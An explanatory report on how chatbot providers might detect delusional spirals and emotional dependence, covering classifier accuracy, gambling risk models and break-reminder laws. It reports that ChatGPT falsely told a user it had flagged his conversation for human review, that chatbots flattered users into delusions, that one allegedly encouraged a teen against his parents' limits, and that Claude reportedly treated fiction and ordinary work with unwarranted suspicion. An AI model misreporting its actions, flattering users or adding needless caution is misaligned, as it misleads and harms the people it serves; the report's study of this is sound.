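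A timer would also have flagged Brooks, since 300 hours over three weeks is more than 14 hours a day, far above any limit under discussion. His case therefore doesn't show that content is better than time for detecting a problem. But the content reveals what the problem was, while a timer would have flagged him and the programmer with the coding agent without distinguishing between them.

Detecting harm also doesn't help if nobody responds. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but that their signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". But Zeff writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running any on these conversations at the time. When Brooks realized what had happened, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, and they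 replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress.

### Classifiers for emotion

The classifiers in the original ChatGPT studies look for affect markers, signs of emotion in what somebody writes or says. Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answers. Five cover the whole conversation and ask about loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. Of the twenty narrower ones, twelve cover features of the user's messages, such as requests for support, six cover features of the chatbot's messages, such as pet names, and two cover a message and its reply together. To save computing, the model is given a narrow question only if it answered yes to a related broad one.

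Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of example conversations. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness or dependence. In the four-week trial, people who started out lonelier tended to show more of the emotional cues. So the classifiers pick up real differences between groups of people, but this requires much less accuracy than judging one person correctly. Phang and colleagues say they use the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise descriptions of individual interactions.

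The classifiers' results also depend on whether people speak or type. In a preliminary run on 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. A company that set a single threshold for both would flag a far larger share of voice users than of text users.

To see how individuals changed, Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each day's conversations that a classifier flagged and fitted a straight line through the daily shares. The slope of the line is a simple version of the rise alarm, applied across conversations. This alarm would be noisy for most people, since someone who has two conversations a day can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on any given day. That is probably one reason the researchers calculated slopes only for people with at least 14 days of use.

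### Sad people and elated people

A system that flagged sadness would mostly flag people who are using a chatbot sensibly, because people look for comfort when they are sad and most of them are in no danger. According to Moore and colleagues, Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are emotional, such as those in which people want support or company.

Conversations that could seriously distort someone's beliefs are rarer than conversations with severely vulnerable users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.5 million Claude conversations with software that lets researchers study patterns without reading the text. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, while about one in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Even if every conversation with severe potential for distortion also showed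 severe vulnerability, more than 70% of the conversations flagged for vulnerability would not have that potential. Vulnerability is still worth recording because the potential for harm was generally higher where users were more vulnerable.

An alarm for sadness would also miss many delusional spirals, because people in them can be thrilled. One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another believed they could see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. The emotion classifiers might have recorded very little in conversations like these, because someone excited about a discovery isn't obviously lonely, vulnerable or dependent. The classifiers apply the narrow questions only after a yes to at least one of the five broad ones. The question about self-esteem might flag some of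 these users, because it covers expressions of worth as well as self-doubt.

A company also can't assume that satisfied users are unharmed. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions. Only some users leave ratings, and they may not be typical, but the result makes sense because people like to hear that they are right.

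A change in mood during a conversation is also a weak sign of its lasting effect. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation but made almost no difference to their emotional health over the month. A monitor that judged conversations by whether people's mood improved would have overestimated how much the friendly chatbots helped.

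Tone is more useful when considered together with content. Despair combined with a suicide plan is more urgent than either a sad message or a question about medication doses. Elation is harmless in someone who has just passed an exam, but more worrying in someone who hasn't slept and believes a chatbot has chosen them to save the world.

### How accurate are the labels?

In the study of 19 chat logs described earlier, Moore and colleagues used a language model to score every message from 0 to 10 for each feature. The model marked a feature as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for self-harm, violence and a few others. They then tested the model on 560 messages, half chosen at random and half chosen because the model had marked a feature in them. Three people rated each message, and the model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time.

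Some of that agreement is luck. The model said yes to 53.4% of the messages and the human majority to 34.1%. If both had handed out their answers at random in these proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.534 × 0.341 + 0.466 × 0.659 = 48.9% of the messages. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the model covers:

κ = (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57.

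The published figure for agreement with human raters is 0.566, which is usually called moderate. The raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar measure, so part of the problem is that people don't agree on what they are looking for.

How much they disagree depends on the feature:

| Feature | Model and human majority (κ) | Human raters with each other (κ) |
|---|---|---|
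| User feels alone or cut off | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| User expresses violent thoughts | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| User expresses a delusional belief | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Each row is based on only 20 messages, so small differences are not reliable. Still, the pattern suggests that delusional spirals will be hard to detect. Loneliness and suicidal thoughts are fairly easy to recognize in a single message, but delusional beliefs are harder, especially for the model. Even the human raters, who knew the definitions well, agreed on grand significance only slightly more often than chance.

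The random half of the test is closer to what a monitor would face. In that half, only 39% of the model's flags were correct, and the model flagged 76% of the messages that the human majority considered positive.

When two of the researchers reviewed the most serious flags by hand, they upheld 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). These are good results for something so rare in hundreds of thousands of messages. The check covered only flagged messages, so it didn't measure how many the model missed. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read, but don't suggest using it to decide whether a conversation is delusional.

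Other detectors of suicidal content have also done well, including the one tested on Ash, though results like the Verily filter's can get much worse on new data. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a detector on 662 conversations of several turns each and reports similarly high performance for self-harm and for harm to others. In most of these conversations, the expert annotators marked the risk at the same turn, so there was usually a clear moment at which an alarm should go off. But 499 of the 662 conversations, about three quarters, were unsafe, so the test can't show how many false alarms the detector would raise among ordinary users.

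These detectors also find only what people disclose, so none of them will flag someone who is thinking about suicide but asks a chatbot only for a pasta recipe.

### Monitoring at scale

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't afford to have a large language model answer dozens of questions about every message. A system from Microsoft deals with this by putting a cheap filter in front of the expensive model. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, defined eight things a chatbot might do that could plausibly harm people:

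- claim to be conscious, to have emotions, to have a body or to have lived a human life
- encourage attachment by saying that it needs the user
- present itself as better than human relationships
- promise to agree with the user whatever happens
- help the user to violate someone else's privacy

The filter converts each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple statistical model estimates how likely each behaviour is. Only suspicious cases go to a language model for a final decision. On real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, this reduced calls to the language model by 97.1%.

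Averaged across the eight behaviours, 86% of the system's flags on human-labelled replies were correct, and it found 76% of the actual cases. It did worst on claims of emotion. The test contained a much higher share of bad replies than ordinary use would. If a quarter of the test's labels were positive, the system wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless cases. At that error rate, only about 16% of its flags would be correct in a setting where 1% of cases are positive. This estimate is probably too low, since harmless replies should be easier to recognize in everyday use than in a test designed to provoke bad behaviour.

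Akpinar and colleagues don't treat a flag as evidence that anyone has been harmed. One affectionate reply may be harmless, and they expect the pattern over many replies to be more informative. When they ran their system on the histories in *DelusionEval*, which come from people who reported delusional spirals, a flagged reply was far more likely to have flagged neighbours than if flags were independent.

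Clustering supports waiting for several flags, but it doesn't show that conversations escalate. A chatbot that plays a devoted lover from the first message to the last would also produce clusters. The system's errors may cluster too, so requiring three flags might not eliminate most false alarms.

The list of eight behaviours also leaves out agreement itself, though it includes a promise of unconditional agreement. A chatbot that told Brooks every day that his mathematics was brilliant might therefore not be flagged for it. The researchers chose behaviours that a reader can recognize in a single reply, but whether praise is excessive depends on whether the mathematics is good.

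Akpinar and colleagues note that most detectors that follow a whole conversation are for catching attackers. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, for example, measures how far the subject has drifted, how much sensitive information has accumulated and how the chatbot's compliance changes. Unlike someone trying to extract secrets, a person sliding into a delusion has no goal that they reach at a particular moment, and nobody can say which message was decisive. Drift is also normal in harmless conversations, such as one that moves from a recipe to a divorce.

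Monitoring can also show whether a chatbot is getting worse for everyone. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in feedback from Claude users between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why. New models came out around then, but the people who send feedback may also have changed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an unflattering trend. According to Santa Clara University, Adler has warned that AI companies tend to publish analyses that make them look good.

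### Fiction, code words and culture

Many people use chatbots for fiction and role-play, and a monitor that treats every line as literal will constantly flag their conversations. Moore and colleagues rewrote their instructions several times to distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Akpinar and colleagues excluded requests for fiction and role-play from their data, so their accuracy figures don't cover these uses.

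Exempting fiction would be a mistake, however, because some spirals begin there. One of the 19 people was writing a screenplay, became attached to a character the chatbot played, and fell in love after receiving love letters from it. Another came to believe, through discussions of science fiction, that they were a character with supernatural powers. A better rule might be to allow dark themes in a story but watch for signs that the story is affecting the person's life, such as a plan to contact the authorities about it.

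People also avoid plain words for suicide, sometimes on purpose. A language model detects these indirect references better than a list of keywords because it can use context. Zeff reports that Adler suggests companies search for concepts instead of exact words. But the context has to be long enough. Moore and colleagues' model saw only the three messages before the one it was judging, so it would have missed the meaning of a code word that the user had explained an hour earlier.

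Nearly all the accuracy figures are for English. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and Moore and colleagues left out eight logs in other languages. Current language models handle many languages well, so the same methods may work beyond English, but a company should test this before relying on them.

Culture is harder to deal with than language. Someone who says that a dead grandmother gives them advice may be describing a delusion or a belief that their whole village shares. The definitions also contain cultural judgements. Moore and colleagues' definition of violent thoughts explicitly includes violence that some cultures accept, such as spanking a child. Judging the chatbot instead of the user, as Microsoft's system does, avoids part of the problem, because a chatbot's claim to have a body, for example, is false in every culture.

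### Privacy

Many people would stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought someone was reading their conversations. The usual response to this concern is that nobody needs to read them. In the ChatGPT and Claude studies, software assigned the labels and the researchers saw only categories or summaries. Microsoft's system bases its labels on the chatbot's replies, so it needs less of what the user wrote. That protects users less than it might seem to, because chatbots often repeat what users tell them. A reply such as "It sounds like your husband hit you again" reveals what the user confided.

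Automated analysis also protects privacy only until it flags a conversation. With so many false alarms, a person has to check before the company does anything drastic, and the conversations they read are the most private ones. A gentler response, such as a more careful reply from the chatbot, wouldn't need a human reader.

Analyzing each conversation separately is the best protection for privacy, but it makes the monitor worse. Sharma and colleagues did this for privacy reasons, so their method couldn't have followed someone like the user who carried a chatbot's personality from chat to chat. To follow a person over weeks, a company has to keep a score for each account. Even if it deletes every message, it still has a record of how that person's state of mind seems to have changed. OpenAI's safety summaries are a compromise, but they expire, so a delusion that grows over several months could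 outlast them.

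## Can signs of dependence be detected, and do they predict harm better?

Some signs of dependence are fairly easy to detect in what people write, while others hardly show up in chat logs. The signs seem to track problems better than time spent with a chatbot does, but most chatbot studies measured both the signs and the problems at the same moment, so it is unclear how well the signs predict later harm.

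### Heavy use and dependence

The World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder are loss of control over playing, giving it priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm. None of them includes a number of hours. A programmer who supervises a coding agent for six hours and then goes home to her family meets none of them. A man who chats for forty minutes a night could meet all of them if he has repeatedly failed to quit, has given up football for it, and keeps chatting even though it leaves him too tired to work.

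Researchers have adapted questionnaires about gaming and smartphones to chatbots. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* asked people to rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Nine of the statements came from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. The table shows five of the ten, plus a statement about distress without access from another scale, quoted in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. For each statement, the last column gives a related sign that a provider might observe without a questionnaire.

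| Criterion | Statement | What a provider might observe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "I frequently find myself opening AI conversational agents" without having meant to | failed attempts to stop |
| Escalation | "I progressively spend more time with AI conversational agents" | increasingly frequent use |
| Priority over other activities | "I have lost interest in previously enjoyable activities" because of AI | talk of withdrawing from people |
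| Continuing despite harm | "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use" | use at night |
| Distress without access | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | distress at endings or model changes |
| Escape from bad moods | "I turn to AI conversational agents to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety" | chatbot as sole confidant |

Other scales focus more on closeness. One in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" but also "I regard this AI as my emotional companion". Someone could agree with the second statement and have no trouble stopping their use of the chatbot.

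### A year of follow-up

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed 114 American adults. In August 2024, they reported how much they used AI for information, entertainment, company or escape. A year later, they filled in the questionnaire on problematic use and reported how often they used AI and for what purposes.

| Measure | When | Correlation with problematic use in 2025 | Shared variation |
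|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional purposes | same survey | 0.69 | 48% |
| Frequency of use | same survey | 0.44 | 19% |
| Loneliness | same survey | 0.29 | 8% |
| Strength of all four motives | a year earlier | 0.55 | 30% |
| Frequency of use | 14 months earlier | 0.22 | 5% |
| Loneliness | 14 months earlier | 0.03 | 0.1% |

People's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use better than how often they used it. However, the comparison between earlier motives and earlier frequency is not entirely fair, because the 2024 frequency question grouped people who never used a platform with people who used it once a day.

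The researchers measured emotional use with two statements, and one of them, about using AI to manage feelings, nearly repeats the last statement in the first table. When they removed that last statement from the problematic-use scale and reran the analysis, the link through emotional use remained about as strong.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured problematic use only once, at the end, so the study can show what comes before it but not whether it leads to anything worse. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. Participants who dropped out had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental-health condition, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases.

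It also gives a reason to doubt that emotional use causes problematic use. A 2024 experiment had assigned some of these people to talk to an AI about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. A year later, they averaged 1.68 on the problematic-use scale and the others averaged 1.52, which is not a statistically significant difference. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

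The best evidence that difficulty stopping predicts serious harm comes from outside chatbot research, where Xiao and colleagues linked children's addictive screen use to later suicidal behaviour. Liu and colleagues linked problematic chatbot use to loneliness, but only in a single survey.

### Six signs in the logs

*From Reliance to Overreliance* shows how often such signs appear in real chats. Annotators read 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, looking for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm from the interaction. They found at least one of the behaviours in 72 conversations and at least one harm in 12, so at most one in six conversations with a sign of overreliance also contained a harm.

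The list of harms also includes dependency and attachment. Emotional dependence on the chatbot occurred with a harm 25 times, but in 11 of those cases the harm was dependency, which is close to counting the same thing twice.

**Failed attempts to stop.** A provider may see a user delete an account and open another, or say they are trying to quit. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed posts from two Reddit forums, one of them for people who feel addicted to chatbots, and classified 153 posts as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. People do try to stop and fail, but those who post there already see their use as a problem, so the posts can't show how well a relapse predicts harm among users in general.

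The donated chats contained only one example of compulsive return to the chatbot. Where timestamps were available, the median chat history covered a few hours, which is too short to show a pattern of relapse. A provider with months of logs could look for one properly.

**Distress at endings or model changes.** After the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems, according to research cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. One person in the donated chats complained that the chatbot no longer sent gifts, flowers and poems. Such distress is itself a harm, but it may not predict worse harm. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, friendly chatbots increased separation distress but made almost no difference to emotional health.

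**Use at night.** The evidence for this sign is strongest in gambling. Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023), in *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, reviewed 58 publications and found general support for late-night play as a marker of risk. For chatbots, there are cases such as the sleepless 13-year-old girl, but mania can also keep people awake, and night-shift workers are normally awake at that time. A change from someone's usual hours would probably be more informative than the hour itself.

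**Increasingly frequent use.** The young adults' answers in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggest that this sign is more useful than session length. However, the correlations in the table above are based on how often people used AI, so they don't test whether an increase in use predicts harm. An increase is easy to calculate from timestamps, but a new job that involves a coding agent would also cause one.

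Only five of more than 12,000 user messages in the donated chats said that the user had no need to talk to others, and none of the language models tested detected any of them. By contrast, most relatives and friends who wrote to the Human Line Project reported isolation when asked about it. Relatives can see someone withdraw, but a provider learns of it only if the user mentions it.

**The chatbot as sole confidant.** Sixteen messages in five conversations presented the chatbot as uniquely able to meet the user's needs. One woman wrote that she was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had nobody else. The best detector identified such messages very well, but one in five messages in the test was a real example, far more than in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 finding about companionship use among people who lack support is a reason to take this sign seriously, though it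 doesn't show whether the lack of support or the companionship use came first.

### How developers test for emotional reliance

OpenAI looks for reliance both in what users write and in how its models reply. It defines concerning reliance as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, a definition close to the criteria of priority and harm.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. It also estimates that 0.03% of messages show these signs, a figure cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If attached users sent as many messages as other users, about one in five of their messages would show signs of attachment (0.03 ÷ 0.15). They probably send more, so the share is likely lower. A monitor that samples a few messages from each account would therefore miss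 many of these users.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the policy on emotional reliance 3.9% of the time. This figure measures the chatbot's behaviour, so it can't show how many users are dependent. Someone may become attached to a chatbot simply because it always answers, even if every reply is appropriate.

### What casinos learn from accounts

Online gambling is the closest working precedent, because operators already score accounts for risk, and regulators in several European countries require them to identify problem gamblers. *Modeling Early Gambling Behavior Using Indicators from Online Lottery Gambling Tracking Data* describes Playscan, which rates customers of the French national lottery green, orange or red based on their wagers, deposits, session durations and play in risky periods over the previous five weeks. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*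 describes Mentor, which sorts a Norwegian operator's customers into four risk levels and updates those levels daily.

Some of these markers come directly from psychiatry. In *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*, Catania and Griffiths (2021) translated the nine diagnostic criteria into measures drawn from the account data of 982 gamblers. They used hours on the site as one measure of preoccupation and a growing number of deposits as a measure of tolerance.

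Ukhov, Bjurgert and colleagues (2020) tested how informative each marker is in a much larger study, *Online Problem Gambling*, which used data from about 1.2 million accounts at the operator LeoVegas. About 6% of these customers had excluded themselves, or been excluded by staff, because of gambling problems. The researchers trained one model for casino players and one for sports bettors to recognize the excluded customers from 40 variables, most of them behavioural.

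For casino players, the amount deposited and the time spent gambling per active day were the most informative variables, apart from being registered in the United Kingdom. Playing for less than about 70 minutes per active day raised the risk score, and playing for longer lowered it. A casino alarm for long play would therefore have flagged people for behavior that lowered their risk scores. However, having more sessions per active day raised the score. The share of bets placed late at night was not among the ten most informative variables in either group.

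Ukhov and colleagues suspect that keen gamblers are less willing to exclude themselves, so the result may reflect who chooses self-exclusion more than who is addicted. Delfabbro and colleagues found in their review that people who exclude themselves or close their accounts generally gamble more often and for longer. Time spent gambling is therefore informative, but whether more of it raises or lowers the predicted risk depends on the model's other inputs and the outcome being predicted.

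The models ranked an excluded customer above a non-excluded one 87% of the time for casino players and 92% for sports bettors. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the accuracy looks less impressive:

| | Casino players | Sports bettors |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded customers whom the alarm finds | 27% | 42% |
| Flagged customers who had been excluded | 45% | 60% |
| The same, if only 0.15% of customers were cases | about 2% | about 3% |

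The last row suggests that if a chatbot provider's model had the same sensitivity and specificity, most of its alarms for something as rare as heightened attachment would still be false.

In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) used a questionnaire to identify problem gamblers, rather than treating exclusion as a stand-in. Of 945 customers of a European online casino, 26% had scores indicating problem gambling. The casino offered the questionnaire in its responsible gambling section, which may have attracted people who were already worried. When comparing problem gamblers with other customers, the better model ranked the problem gambler higher 73% of the time. Session length was not among its nine most important variables.

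The problem gamblers had gambled on fewer days in the previous month than the others (5.8 against 8.3) and had bet less than half as much money in total, probably because 46% of them had taken a break from gambling, compared with 12% of the others. On the days they gambled, they lost an average of €68, while the others won an average of €4. An alarm based on total use would have rated the problem gamblers as safer because many of them were trying to stop. The same could happen with a chatbot user who deletes the app every few days and then comes back for a night.

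Six of the nine variables were about money, such as losses per session and how often people emptied their accounts. Chatbots have no equivalent of a lost deposit, so behaviour alone may be less useful for detecting dependence on them. But chatbot providers also have the text of conversations, in which people sometimes write that they can't stop.

The gambling research also has weaknesses that chatbot companies could easily repeat. Delfabbro and colleagues found only six studies that checked behaviour against gamblers' own reports of problems. Models were poor at distinguishing gamblers at moderate risk from those at no risk, even though an early warning would be most useful at moderate risk. Several of the researchers work for gambling operators, and Auer developed Mentor, so they have an interest in showing that such systems work.

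### Distress, comfort and enthusiasm

One objection to dependence scales is that they partly measure the distress they are supposed to predict. One of the ten statements used to measure problematic use is about turning to a chatbot because of helplessness or anxiety, so anxious people score higher from the start. But this overlap can't easily explain the whole link with loneliness. If that statement correlated with loneliness at 0.6 and the other nine not at all, the total score would correlate with loneliness at only about 0.09, given how strongly the ten answers correlate with one another. That is well below the observed 0.29.

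The overlap matters more if someone uses a high score as proof that the chatbot caused the distress. A high score can still serve as a warning sign if it shows only that the person is struggling, but asking them directly about their mood might work just as well.

Attachment may also comfort some people. One woman in the donated chats told her chatbot that she would always love it and thanked it for helping her through some of the hardest times of her life. The paper gives this as an example of attachment, which it lists as a harm. The chatbot had encouraged her to seek support from other people. She had also written that she had nothing else to live for, so it would be rash to call the relationship harmless or to take it away from her. In the 2024 experiment that preceded *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, attachment increased over five weeks of social and emotional use, but self-reported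 dependence did not.

Enthusiasm is hard to separate from dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, agreeing that chatbots are exciting was as strongly linked to dependence (0.44) as agreeing that one relies on them too much. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, 62% of the signs were people sharing their private lives or treating the chatbot as a real companion, which many people do without losing control. Critics cited in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* argue against treating intensive ChatGPT use as an illness without clear evidence of lost control, distress and damage to everyday life.

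That study's scoring supports their point. Someone could strongly agree that they constantly think about chatbots, often open one without meaning to, spend more and more time with them and become fully absorbed, but strongly disagree with the other six statements, including those about lost sleep, neglected tasks and abandoned interests. Their total would be 4 × 5 + 6 × 1 = 26 points, which is at the 90th percentile of the sample. An alarm based on the total could flag this person, who may simply have found a new hobby, unless it also required a sign of harm.

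## Do break reminders and time limits work?

Break reminders and time limits probably help only a little. In online gambling, the closest comparison, about one player in a hundred stops when a pop-up suggests it. Experiments that cut people's social media use have found small or uncertain gains in well-being. No published trial seems to have given break reminders to some chatbot users and not to others. Lawmakers have required the reminders anyway, and some have also started to limit minors' time.

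### The rules

Since November 2025, companies that offer AI companions in New York have had to remind every user that they are not communicating with a human. The statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice doesn't have to suggest a break.

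California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbot companies to remind users to take breaks, but only users they know are minors. Companies must show the reminder by default at least every three hours, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. It must also state that the chatbot is not human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the law.

Other states copied the three-hour interval but changed the details. The table draws on MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (which compares the three West Coast laws) and the Chinese rules. The starting dates for the later state laws come from *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

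| Place | In force | Interval | Users covered | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | 3 hours | everyone | not a human |
| California | January 2026 | 3 hours | known minors | not a human, take a break |
| China | July 2026 | 2 hours | everyone | watch your time |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | 2027 | 3 hours | everyone | this is AI |
| Idaho, Nebraska | 2027 | 3 hours | minors | this is AI |
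| Oregon | 2027 | 3 hours | known or likely minors | this is AI, take a break |
| Connecticut, Washington | 2027 | 3 hours for adults, 1 hour for minors | everyone | this is AI |

A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 would get no reminder in California unless the company knew the user was a minor. In Oregon, the company would have to send one if it had reason to believe the user was a minor.

China's rules apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude work assistants, customer service and learning tools, so the programmer with the coding agent would not get a reminder. Besides the two-hour notice, providers must show a prominent message that the content is AI-generated when they notice signs of excessive dependence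 or addiction.

Latham & Watkins list the two-hour notice as another duty towards users who show signs of dependence, which seems to be a misreading. In the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the notice is in a separate sentence and applies to continuous use by any user. China therefore uses both kinds of trigger, time spent in continuous use and signs of dependence.

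The Chinese rules also forbid virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Providers must offer a mode for minors with settings that include time limits, but the rules don't specify a number of hours.

In the United States, actual limits are newer. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill. The law also amends the section of California's code that contains the three-hour reminder (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

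The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would have required more frequent reminders, one every 30 minutes, as introduced in October 2025. It would also have banned AI companions for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

A later New York law, signed in October 2026, prohibits twelve chatbot behaviours towards minors from January 2027, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). None of the behaviours the article describes depends on how long the minor has been chatting.

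### When does an interaction continue?

New York's notification section does not define how long a pause must be to end a "continuing" interaction. The cutoff can determine who gets a reminder, as with any alarm based on session length.

Suppose the chatter from the first section, who opens 10 ten-minute chats between 8 a.m. and 9:40 p.m., is talking to a companion chatbot. If the whole day counts as one interaction, New York's rule produces five notices, one at the start and one after three, six, nine and twelve hours. China's interval would produce six, and Washington's hourly interval for minors would produce thirteen. If each chat counts separately, the chatter gets New York's opening notice once and no timed reminders under any of the three rules.

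Neither count is obviously wrong, because the user returns to the companion all day but spends less than two hours writing to it. A company that wants to send fewer reminders has a reason to prefer the second count, and a regulator who wants to compare companies would have to require one method.

### Where did three hours come from?

There is little sign that California's three-hour interval for break reminders came from research. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of SB 243, describes the reminder but gives no evidence for choosing three hours over one or five. New York had already enacted the same interval, so California may have adopted it from there.

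The analysis cites a figure of around two hours a day for Character.AI's average user. If that is right, the average user would never see a three-hour notice, even if they did all their chatting in one sitting. But the figure comes from a website that collects statistics, and the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed typically reported closer to half an hour.

Most of the committee's evidence consists of individual tragedies. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of increasing isolation and intimate conversations with a Character.AI character. A Belgian man who was anxious about the climate came to believe that his chatbot was a real person, and the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. These cases are good reasons to regulate what chatbots say to suicidal people, but they don't show that a notice after three hours would have helped. The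 analysis also doesn't give the length of any of the conversations.

In a third case, the parents of an autistic 17-year-old in Texas tried to restrict his chatbot use, and the chatbot allegedly told him that it was not surprised when children killed their parents after abuse. A time limit can therefore provoke a conflict in which the chatbot takes the user's side. This is a reason to have the company enforce the limit, since the company can at least stop its chatbot from arguing against the limit.

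In July 2025, SB 243 still covered all users, and its notice said only that the chatbot was not human. The final version covers known minors and adds a suggestion to take a break. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also requires evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal thoughts, although it doesn't define them. It doesn't require the break reminder to be evidence-based and only sets a fixed number of hours between reminders.

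The committee's own argument weakens the case for the notice it was considering, which would tell users that a chatbot is not human. TechNet, a trade group, objected that people are unlikely to mistake a general-purpose chatbot for a human. The committee replied that the bill was about the psychological consequences of intense relationships with chatbots, not about tricking users. That reply is sensible, but the notice would mainly help people who have been tricked.

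Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gave a better reason. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he argues that people who know they are talking to an AI can still begin to react as if it were human. The notice is supposed to interrupt this before they become attached. His argument is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing attachment in people who do and don't get the notice. It also suggests that three hours is too long to wait, since a conversation can become intimate in twenty minutes.

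Many delusions don't depend on believing that the chatbot is human, so a notice that it isn't human doesn't address them. Allan Brooks might have seen about a hundred of these notices in 300 hours with ChatGPT, and he could have agreed with every one and still believed in his new mathematics. People who believe that their chatbot is a conscious AI wouldn't disagree with the notice either. A message that the chatbot often praises bad ideas would have been more useful to Brooks.

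### What companies do

OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025. In its announcement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, the company promised gentle reminders during long sessions but did not specify how many minutes would trigger one. Users saw a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break, with a button to keep chatting. The reminder is a soft intervention by design, since users can dismiss it with one click.

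In December 2024, Character.AI announced a notice for users who had spent an hour on the platform. *Taking Bold Steps to Keep Teen Users Safe on Character.AI* (2025) announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by 25 November 2025. Until then, the company limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce the limit further. The limit was a way of winding down the service for minors, so it provides little evidence about whether a permanent two-hour limit would help.

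Anthropic's reminder is different because it goes to Claude, not the user. When a conversation becomes long, Anthropic's software can add a hidden note to the end of the user's message. According to Anthropic's published instructions for Claude, the note helps Claude remember its instructions. It is therefore a response to drift, and it depends on the length of the conversation rather than the time spent.

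Besides repeating old instructions, the version that users noticed in the summer of 2025 told Claude to avoid flattery, assess ideas critically, and look out for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality. Many users complained that Claude became cold or suspicious halfway through a conversation, and some said it had suggested professional help when they were discussing fiction or ordinary work.

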